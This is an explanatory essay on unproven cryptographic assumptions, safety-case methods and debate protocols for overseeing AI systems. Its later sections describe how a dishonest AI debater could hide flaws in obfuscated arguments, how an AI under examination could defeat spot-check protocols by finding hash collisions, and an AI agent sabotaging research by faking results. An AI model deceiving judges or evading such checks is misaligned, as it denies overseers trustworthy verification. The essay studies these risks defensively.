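The two main winners of NIST's competition are ML-KEM, which lets strangers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Both use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry keeps the keys short. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on such lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who had seen the papers in advance, explains that the algorithm's running time grows like $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had believed that the time needed for an attack would grow much faster.

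CIRG estimates that the new attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even for the smallest keys. The older attacks are also impractical, but much faster. In both standards $n$ is 256, so if the hidden constant were 1, the formula would give $256^8 = 2^{64}$ steps, which would be alarming. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use these standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change than through the new attack.

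The discovery is still a reason to lower one's long-term credence in structured lattices. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, though nobody knows whether they will help at the sizes in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards. CIRG also mentions that other researchers have used the refutation of ETH to find slightly faster attacks on structured lattices for ordinary computers, although again the gain is only asymptotic.

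Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for schemes that use unstructured lattices, which are slower and have longer keys than those that use structured ones. As with the knapsack scheme and SIKE, the extra structure that makes a scheme convenient also gives attackers something to exploit.

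In 2024, a researcher claimed to have found a fast quantum attack on lattice problems. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, recounts that two people independently found a fatal mistake eight days later. Shamir still thought the episode showed how much remained to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. Craig Gentry, who used lattices to build the first scheme for computing on encrypted data, was less impressed. The 2026 result makes Shamir's reaction seem more reasonable.

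### The weaknesses announced in December

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They also say that the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms.

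The US government and both companies want everyone to move to the post-quantum standards faster. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the public-key schemes those standards replace, because moving faster would not help otherwise. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the matter and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Days earlier, Privacy International had called rumours of a threat to RSA unfounded.

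Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The move is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than the wording of the statement. But if they thought attackers could already exploit the weaknesses, they would probably have set a deadline of days or weeks.

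The announcement named no algorithm, so a safety team without access to the details has to reduce its credence in several schemes at once. It can't tell whether the weaknesses make keys slightly less secure, as with erosion, or will lead to a collapse like SIKE's. Wikström (2019) had described this effect in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observing that a party who breaks one assumption, construction or system can reduce trust in any other.

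The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser concluded from the available evidence that the mathematical foundations of digital security are not beginning to crumble (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that confidence should depend on how well systems withstand serious attempts to break them and adapt to what those attempts find, and that designers should choose key sizes with AI-assisted attacks in mind. Goldwasser helped to found the field, and the article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

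Her view of what should justify confidence seems right, but it is hard to apply when the results of the best attempts are secret. The public can see that AES and unstructured lattices have withstood AI attacks so far, but the people with the most relevant evidence about RSA and elliptic curves aren't sharing it.

### Security margins and hybrids

Cryptographers use schemes without being certain they are secure, and one precaution is to make them stronger than known attacks require. AES has three more rounds than the best attack can break, and CIRG recommends the highest security level of the new standards that each application can support. Privacy International suggests moving from 2,048-bit to 4,096-bit RSA keys if factoring records approach 2,048 bits. Such margins work well against gradual improvements in attacks, but they would not have protected users of SIKE from the sudden break of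 that scheme.

A hybrid can stay secure even if one of its schemes is completely broken. Two people who want to exchange messages can agree on one key with an elliptic-curve scheme and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make the key they use. An eavesdropper needs both keys to compute the result, so if the hash function is secure, the messages are safe as long as at least one scheme is unbroken. With signatures, the company's server could reject any instruction that lacks valid signatures from two different schemes.

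A hybrid helps less if its schemes are likely to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But suppose half of each scheme's risk comes from a single discovery that would break both, such as a fast algorithm for a wide range of problems. The chance that both fail is then about 5.3%, so the hybrid removes less than half the risk of using one scheme alone. This is why CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. An elliptic-curve scheme and a lattice scheme make a good pair, and would still protect messages if the weaknesses announced in December turned out to affect elliptic curves.

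### Public competitions

Competitions put schemes under attack before anyone depends on them, which makes the failures they uncover useful. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2020) surveys contests from the 1970s onwards and examines how far their procedures reduce risk. Based on the 15 candidates in the contest that produced AES, a new cipher has an estimated chance of about one in three of being publicly broken within a year.

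A competition works less well if attackers report only their successes. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which schemes their models failed to break, what they tried, and how much effort they spent. Safety teams could then estimate how much each failed attempt should raise their credence in a scheme.

### Readiness to replace algorithms

The remaining precaution is to be able to replace an algorithm quickly. Otto reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), in its 2 December advisory, told organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use and deal with equipment they can't update, and that it treated ease of replacement as at least as important as strength. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030.

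Suppose two companies use the same scheme, and each year there is a 6% chance that someone publishes an attack on it. Over five years, both have about a 27% chance of needing to replace it. If one company can replace it in a week and the other needs two years, the second will be exposed for about a hundred times as long. The first company's advantage disappears if the attacker keeps the discovery secret, since neither company will know to switch.

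Replacing a scheme also protects signatures better than secrets. Once the company's server stops accepting the old signatures, a forger gains nothing by learning to produce them. But an eavesdropper may have kept copies of encrypted messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A company that needs to keep a message secret for twenty years needs its encryption scheme to remain unbroken for that long, however quickly it can switch to another.

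In the signature example, replacing the company's signature scheme also requires a valid signature. If the old scheme fails, an attacker could forge the instruction that installs a new key and lock the company out of its own server. The company should therefore protect that instruction with a second scheme, such as hash-based signatures, that relies on a different assumption, and install that scheme before any sign of trouble.

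## How safety engineers treat assumptions they cannot verify

For decades, safety engineers have written assumptions they can't prove into safety cases. A nuclear engineer can't prove how high the next tsunami will be, just as a cryptographer can't prove that factoring is hard. Safety engineers have standard ways to record an assumption, challenge it and limit the damage if it is false, though these methods suit physical assumptions better than mathematical ones.

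### Recording an assumption

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began to develop in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The last column shows how the company in the signature example might use them.

| Element | What it contains | In the signature example |
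|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Nobody without the secret key can change the safeguards |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it | Anyone who could forge a signature could factor the public number |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The proof of that theorem |
| Context | Background that readers need | The key length and the period of use |
| Assumption | A statement the authors deliberately leave unsupported | Nobody can factor the company's number during the deployment |
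| Justification | A reason for the authors' approach | Why the team chose this scheme |

An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it and doesn't have to be repeated there. Someone who opens a long safety case at page 40 may therefore find well-supported claims and not realise that they all depend on an assumption on page 3. Reviewers need to list the assumptions and trace which claims depend on each one.

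SCSC recommends that reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then look for gaps and circular reasoning, then check that everything is spelled out, and only then try to defeat it. They should also audit the evidence, for example by checking that a test report exists and supports the claim that cites it. An assumption has no evidence to audit, so reviewers mostly have to try to defeat it. A reviewer with counter-evidence adds it to the diagram with a dashed arrow, and if the challenge succeeds, a large cross goes over the assumption.

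The cross is either present or absent, so if a new algorithm lowers a team's credence in an assumption from 0.97 to 0.9, the team can record an unresolved challenge, but the diagram won't show how much doubt it adds. However, GSN lets authors attach a separate argument about confidence to the link between a claim and an assumption. A team that relies on a hardness assumption could use this argument to describe who has looked for a fast algorithm and how hard they tried.

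### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a published factorisation of a 2,048-bit key. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as the discovery that a test report covers an older version of the key generator. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The loose reduction described earlier, which guaranteed only 40 bits of security, would be an example.

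Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to the method they proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, including the claim that the system is safe. The team has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after assessing how likely and how serious the harm would be.

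Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be thorough enough that no credible new information would change the decision. An argument that depends on an unproven conjecture can't fully meet this standard, because a refutation would change the decision. The conjecture therefore belongs among the residual doubts, where somebody has to assess it and accept the risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category for doubts about events outside the developer's control, which would fit an outsider's discovery of a new algorithm.

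They also point out that such doubts can be hard to assess. In their example, a safety case relies on monitoring to catch new types of cyberattack. The team can't be sure that its monitoring would notice an attack nobody has thought of, and it can't easily estimate the risk from one. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which for cryptography would include being able to replace an algorithm quickly.

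Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work, so Barrett and colleagues recommend having outside reviewers attack the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

A team that dismisses a defeater should record its reasons and the assumptions behind them, as *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. Suppose a team dismissed the possibility of a faster lattice algorithm in 2024 because human specialists had failed to find one. Reviewers reading the card in 2026 would have known to reconsider, since AI systems were by then also searching for one.

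*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes how some engineers measure confidence by counting the defeaters (doubts about the safety argument) they have resolved. A team that has resolved 18 of 20 reports "18|20". The measure is hard to interpret because a team that barely looks for defeaters, finds two and resolves both would have a perfect score.

### A claim and the confidence in it

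A safety case might claim that a reactor's emergency shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to work). The assessors might be 95% confident that this claim is true. In 2007 Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright argued that a safety case needs to state both the failure rate and the confidence. Without the confidence figure, nobody can tell whether an ambitious claim has thin or solid evidence behind it.

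One way to reach 95% confidence is to test the system 30,000 times without a failure. A system that failed on average once in 10,000 demands would have only a 5% chance of passing, since $0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies and that the testers would have noticed a failure. Any doubt about those assumptions adds to the 5%.

The 5% can matter far more than the claim itself. If the claim is false and the assessors know nothing else about the system, they have to allow for the possibility that it fails every time. The chance that it fails on the next demand could then be as high as

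$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.05,$$

or one in 20. Strengthening the claim to one failure in a million, with the same confidence, would hardly change this. To get the worst case down to one in 1,000, the assessors would need 99.91% confidence in the original claim.

An easier solution is to add a second argument for a weaker claim. Suppose a simple backup guarantees that the system fails no more than once in 100 demands, even if the main claim is wrong. The worst-case probability of failure per demand is then $0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$, or about one in 1,700. Strigini (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why regulators are right to welcome evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. The backup helps most before the system has built up a record of safe operation.

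If a theorem's guarantee depends on a conjecture that turns out to be false, the theorem gives no limit on the risk, so any backup has to come from elsewhere in the safety case.

### Argument legs

A team can also support the same claim with several separate lines of argument, called argument legs. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of showing that a program contains no unreachable code. Such code is hazardous because a fault might cause it to run. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the doubts about the two are independent, the remaining doubt is $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

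The 99.5% figure assumes independence. If the team is only 90% sure of that assumption, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. That seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and the test results still have value even if the code analysis shares their weaknesses. They note elsewhere in the report that two overlapping legs of evidence give at least as much confidence as the stronger one. Using 95% for the case where independence fails gives $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95$, or about 99%.

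When a safety case supports a claim with separate arguments, or "legs", their independence matters more if each leg is weak. Two legs that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if they were independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Legs that look different can still share a flaw, for example if both use the same mistaken model of the system. Hybrid cryptography has the same problem when one discovery could break both schemes.

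In 2007, Littlewood and Wright mathematically analysed a safety argument with two legs, testing and verification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. But they also found that adding a second leg could lower confidence even when all its evidence was favourable.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a team checks a system against a written specification and starts with these credences:

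- 0.6 that the system is safe and the specification is sound
- 0.3 that the system is unsafe and the specification is sound
- 0.1 that the system is unsafe and the specification is so weak that any system would meet it

The team uses strict analyses that often raise false alarms. If the specification is sound, a safe system passes each analysis half the time and an unsafe system never passes, but under a weak specification both pass every analysis.

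If the system passes one analysis, the possibility that it is safe has weight $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, against 0.1 for the weak specification, so the team's credence that the system is safe rises to 0.75. If it then passes a second analysis, the weights are 0.15 and 0.1, and the credence falls back to 0.6. Either pass alone would raise the team's credence, but passing both suggests that the specification may be too easy to meet. A team that receives several machine-checked proofs about the same system should check whether they all use the same specification.

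Littlewood and Wright left open how often this happens with real systems. A second leg probably helps in most cases, provided the team has looked for assumptions that both legs share.

### Seven components of an AI safety case

Each leg of an argument supports a claim separately, but many claims hold only if every step beneath them does. Barrett and colleagues studied an example from a safety case about cyber misuse, the claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting down the model within another day. Each step needs good evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant, which makes six components. The seventh is that the steps follow one another without delay.

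They tried two ways of combining confidence in the components. The product method multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. With made-up, fairly pessimistic inputs, such as 0.6 for the evidence about detection, the product method gave an overall confidence of 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

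They then asked how much confidence each component would need for the whole fragment to reach 95%. Under the product method the answer is the number whose seventh power is 0.95, or about 0.9927. It is easy to check by repeated squaring:

$$0.9927^2 \approx 0.98545, \qquad 0.9927^4 \approx 0.97111,$$

$$0.9927^7 \approx 0.97111 \times 0.98545 \times 0.9927 \approx 0.950.$$

Under the sum-of-doubts method, the seven components share a total doubt of 0.05, so each can have a doubt of about 0.0071, or a confidence of 0.9929. Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in every component. If confidence in each were only 95%, the product would be about 70%.

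The components are unlikely to be independent, because the same staff and budget may support all three steps. If failures tend to occur together, the chance that every component holds is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. If all seven always hold or fail together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. The sum-of-doubts figure is a lower limit however the components are related.

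Seven components are only a small part of a safety case. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence under either method. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because writing down another necessary step always lowers the result, even if the argument already depended on it. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, but they say the product method is right for this fragment. An unproven assumption held with 95% confidence would account for all the doubt the fragment can have, so the other six components would have to be certain.

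### Whether to quantify confidence at all

Many safety engineers distrust calculations of how much confidence a safety case deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016, with a follow-up paper in 2017), examined twelve techniques for making these calculations. Graydon and Holloway changed some details in the inventors' published worked examples, and nine of the techniques gave implausible results. For two of the other three, the inventors hadn't published an example that could be reproduced.

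In one of their examples, a system has 21 hazards. When the evidence on all of them is favourable, the technique rates the safety argument at 0.80 out of 1. If the evidence on one hazard becomes strongly unfavourable, the rating falls only to 0.77, because the favourable evidence on the others outweighs it. If the engineers then relabel 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the rating drops to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knows about it has changed.

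Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the engineers were 85% confident that their list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86.4%. It would be strange to be that confident in a system's safety with almost no confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

They complain more broadly that the inventors offered illustrations instead of evidence that the numbers were right. They also worry that people may trust a figure more than they should because it is precise. Practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion.

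Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. They concede that numbers contributed to the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on low risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather. They propose calculating confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument to be logically sound. If the hazard list was almost certainly incomplete, reviewers would reject the argument before any calculation. Their formula would also give that argument very low confidence, because it multiplies confidence in the hazard list by confidence in the rest of the argument. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the result is 76.5% with the original list, which has 85% confidence, and 0.09% with the discredited list, which has 0.1%.

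This answers the counterexamples well, but it doesn't supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway want, which is that different assessors reach similar figures and that systems with low figures have more accidents. Until somebody shows this, a figure such as 95% is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than as the sole basis for deciding whether to approve a system.

### The tsunami assumption at Fukushima Daiichi

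The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant originally assumed a tsunami no more than 3.1 metres high, based on a wave that had reached a nearby port in 1960. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. Four of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 4, stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

TEPCO didn't use GSN, but its argument is easy to reconstruct. The top claim is that the reactors will remain safe after an earthquake. This requires keeping the fuel cool, which requires electricity. If the earthquake cuts off outside power, diesel generators at the plant will supply electricity, and there are enough of them to keep the fuel cool even if some fail. The maximum tsunami height is an assumption about the site, so all these claims depend on it.

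On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, water flooded the site to about 14 to 15 metres above sea level. Twelve of the plant's 13 generators stopped working, and three reactors melted down. Some of the 12 generators had stayed dry but were useless because the water had reached their electrical panels.

The evidence of the generators' reliability was still true, but it no longer supported the claim that the plant would have power. Suppose a reactor has two generators and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But if one power cut in 1,000 comes with a wave that floods both, the chance is about 11 times as high, and adding a third generator in the same basement would barely reduce it.

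In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that a large earthquake further along the coast could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The calculation relied on a disputed view of where such earthquakes could occur, and TEPCO asked a civil engineering society to study the question. By March 2011, TEPCO had not built defences against a wave of that size. Under Assurance 2.0, the calculation would have been an unresolved defeater, and the claim that the plant was safe would have counted as unsupported from 2008.

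Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should maintain a safety case for as long as the system exists, and they cite an earlier criticism of safety cases that become "shelf-ware". TEPCO did update its tsunami assumption, but having a revised figure made it easier to treat the new calculation as a research question when it should have been a reason to doubt the plant's safety.

### Safety factors and sudden discoveries

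Engineers often use a safety factor to guard against errors in a physical assumption. An aircraft's structure, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. They can test this by bending a wing until it breaks. When Airbus did so with the A380 in 2006, the wing broke slightly below the required load, and Airbus strengthened it. The test measured the shortfall, so the engineers knew how much strength to add. Cracks in a wing also usually grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time.

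A margin can work against a sudden event too, if engineers have some idea of how large the event could be. The Onagawa nuclear plant, closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its designers had put it on ground 14.8 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely. Written records and layers of sand from past tsunamis give engineers some basis for choosing a height.

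Key length is the nearest thing to a safety factor in cryptography, and it works when attacks improve gradually, as they have for factoring. Suppose the best attack on an $n$-bit key takes $2^n$ steps, and a cautious team uses 192 bits instead of 128, a safety factor of 1.5. If someone finds an attack that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps, the team is still safe, because $2^{96}$ steps would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 2.5 trillion years. But if the new attack takes $n^3$ steps, breaking the longer key takes about seven million steps instead of two million, and the same computer would finish in less than a hundredth of a second.

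Engineers can test a wing by bending it, but they have no equivalent test for a mathematical assumption. They can measure how close today's attacks come to breaking a key, but not how close somebody is to finding a new kind of attack. An encryption scheme also doesn't wear out, so it shows no damage before it fails, and any false assumption about it was already false when the engineers adopted it.

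A discovery can also simultaneously affect every system that relies on the assumption, whereas the 2011 tsunami struck one stretch of coast. Unlike a tsunami, attackers deliberately search for the weakest scheme. A team can't estimate the chance of a new attack from past attacks as confidently as it might estimate the chance of a flood from past floods.

Mathematical assumptions have some advantages. A conjecture is usually much more precise than assumptions like "we have identified all credible hazards", so reviewers can agree on what would show it to be false. A conjecture can also be settled for good, whereas measurements can't prove an assumption about the height of the next tsunami. Once somebody proves a conjecture, any argument that listed it as an assumption can list it as a proven claim instead.

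## AI safety arguments that rest on conjectures

Proving conjectures would help current AI safety arguments less than one might expect. The best-developed mathematical proposals are ways for people to judge work that they couldn't do or fully check themselves. Most of the theorems behind these proposals don't assume that any problem is hard. The proposals depend instead on how AI systems behave after training and on how reliable the human judges are.

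### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The judge doesn't need to master the subject, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

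Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a hundred. Alice has to split her total, say into 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above 50. Bob knows there are only 10 in the upper half, so he challenges the 11, and Alice has to split it again. After about seven splits they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, and the judge can check that it equals 7 × 13. If Alice had told the truth, Bob's challenges would have failed.

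Each extra round doubles the range of numbers a debate can cover. Irving and colleagues' theorem generalises this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every such problem has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play by both debaters leads to the right answer.

It has been proved, without relying on a conjecture, that debate with optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. The importance of this theorem does depend on a conjecture. A judge can already decide problems in NP by checking one system's answer and supporting evidence, so debate lets the judge decide more problems only if PSPACE is larger than NP, which nobody has proved. If the two classes were equal, debate would be less useful than it looks, but this would not make it less safe.

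Safety depends on the assumptions about the debaters, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. If Alice and Bob were arguing about primes with up to 200 digits, Bob would have to count the primes in enormous ranges to know which half to challenge. The best method Irving and colleagues cite would take around $10^{100}$ steps. They also rely on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is false for some type of question, training could reward the debater who lies. They describe their complexity results as "analogies only".

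### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in tests of debate between people, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but anyone who could always tell which part to challenge could factor the number. If the debaters keep splitting the claim, almost every step that a judge might check will be true.

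Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried by physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater keeps choosing subclaims that are probably true if the debater's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

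If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, for which a fast randomised test can check a written proof. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

The RSA-2048 example also shows a hardness assumption working against safety. If factoring were easy, the honest debater would know which half to challenge.

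### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring one debater to carry out the task and write down every step. The other debater names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement, the theorem shows that an honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ steps of computation and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$.

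The theorem needs no hardness assumption, but it does require that a person with enough time could check the whole record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. The theorem is then still true, but nobody can use it for that computation.

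People also disagree, so a second theorem treats human judgements as random. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to decide whether a study has a serious flaw. Alice predicts that three quarters of human raters would say it has one. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters and rules against Alice if their answers are too far from her prediction.

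This version requires a Lipschitz condition, meaning that if the probability of each human judgement changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$ for some fixed $K$. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can increase that probability. The number of human judgements is proportional to $K^2$, so the method saves effort only when $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. In the worst case, $K$ is about as large as $T$. If $K$ is larger than the team assumed, many small errors could add up to a wrong answer even though no single step is wrong enough for Bob to win a challenge.

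The constants are a problem even when the condition holds. With $K=1$, the published protocol asks human raters about the disputed step

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

times. This number is the same for a short task and a long one, but no company could afford it for every training example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, and a better analysis might reduce the number considerably.

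### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer protocol that gives the debaters different jobs. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of looking for a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. If she is right about the direction, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate turns out to be. A human judge settles the last round.

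Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she earns little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. In the RSA-2048 dispute, Bob would no longer need to know which half of the claim is false.

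The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on most questions, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting and $\rho$ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. And whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes if Bob uses enough computation. Alice therefore does best by being right nearly all the time. A second theorem makes this precise for a game in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply.

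The first part requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims and her argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each could make it certain that one of them is wrong. With $d=3$, an honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/256 for the first kind of argument and 1/100,000,000 for the second, which is too small to be much use in training.

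Alice can't reliably win with an unstable argument, even if it is correct. Instability therefore makes the protocol reject some true answers, but it doesn't make it accept false ones. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

Safety depends on the second part of the theorem, which assumes no hardness conjecture. However, the proof constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. A good strategy for Bob helps only if training finds it, just as a collision-finding program is harmful only if someone discovers it. If training produces a weaker Bob, Alice may win with false claims even though the theorem is true.

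Bob may also need far more computation than Alice. The bound on his size includes the factor $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. For $q=10$, this factor is about ten billion, and the bound includes several others. It is only an upper bound, so a much smaller Bob might be enough.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers, now coauthors, found and fixed the error. Like the error in OCB2's proof, it was unrelated to any conjecture.

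### Checking one system with spot checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They show that one system is enough if its result is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong.

Suppose an analysis uses a million human judgements, and its conclusion would still hold if up to 1% of them were wrong. The AI system predicts all the judgements and publishes a hash that commits it to its predictions. A person then picks 500 at random and checks them. If more than 1% of the predictions are wrong, the chance that all 500 are right is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The system also has to prove that the conclusion follows from the predictions, and this proof can be quick to check.

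This is a conditional guarantee in the strict sense, because it assumes that the system can't find collisions in the hash function. If it could, it might change its predictions after learning which ones the person had picked, and the checks would be worthless. Chen and colleagues describe another protocol, for work that relies on a database with a suitable algebraic structure. This protocol assumes that Module-SIS, a problem on structured lattices, is hard. Anthropic's November results have already reduced confidence in structured lattices. In both protocols the potential attacker is the AI system under examination, and AI systems have recently become very good at finding cryptographic weaknesses.

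A team that doesn't trust these assumptions could use other protocols from Chen and colleagues, which work for robust computations against a system with unlimited computing power. These protocols would remove the conjecture from the safety case, but they take many more rounds and more of the checker's time.

Both versions need robustness. If the conclusion depends on a single judgement in a million, 500 random checks will almost certainly miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-system method of this general type works for every computation, so some restriction is unavoidable.

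### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a complete argument would need. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. Debate trains the agent to give correct answers, and this training continues while the agent is in use.

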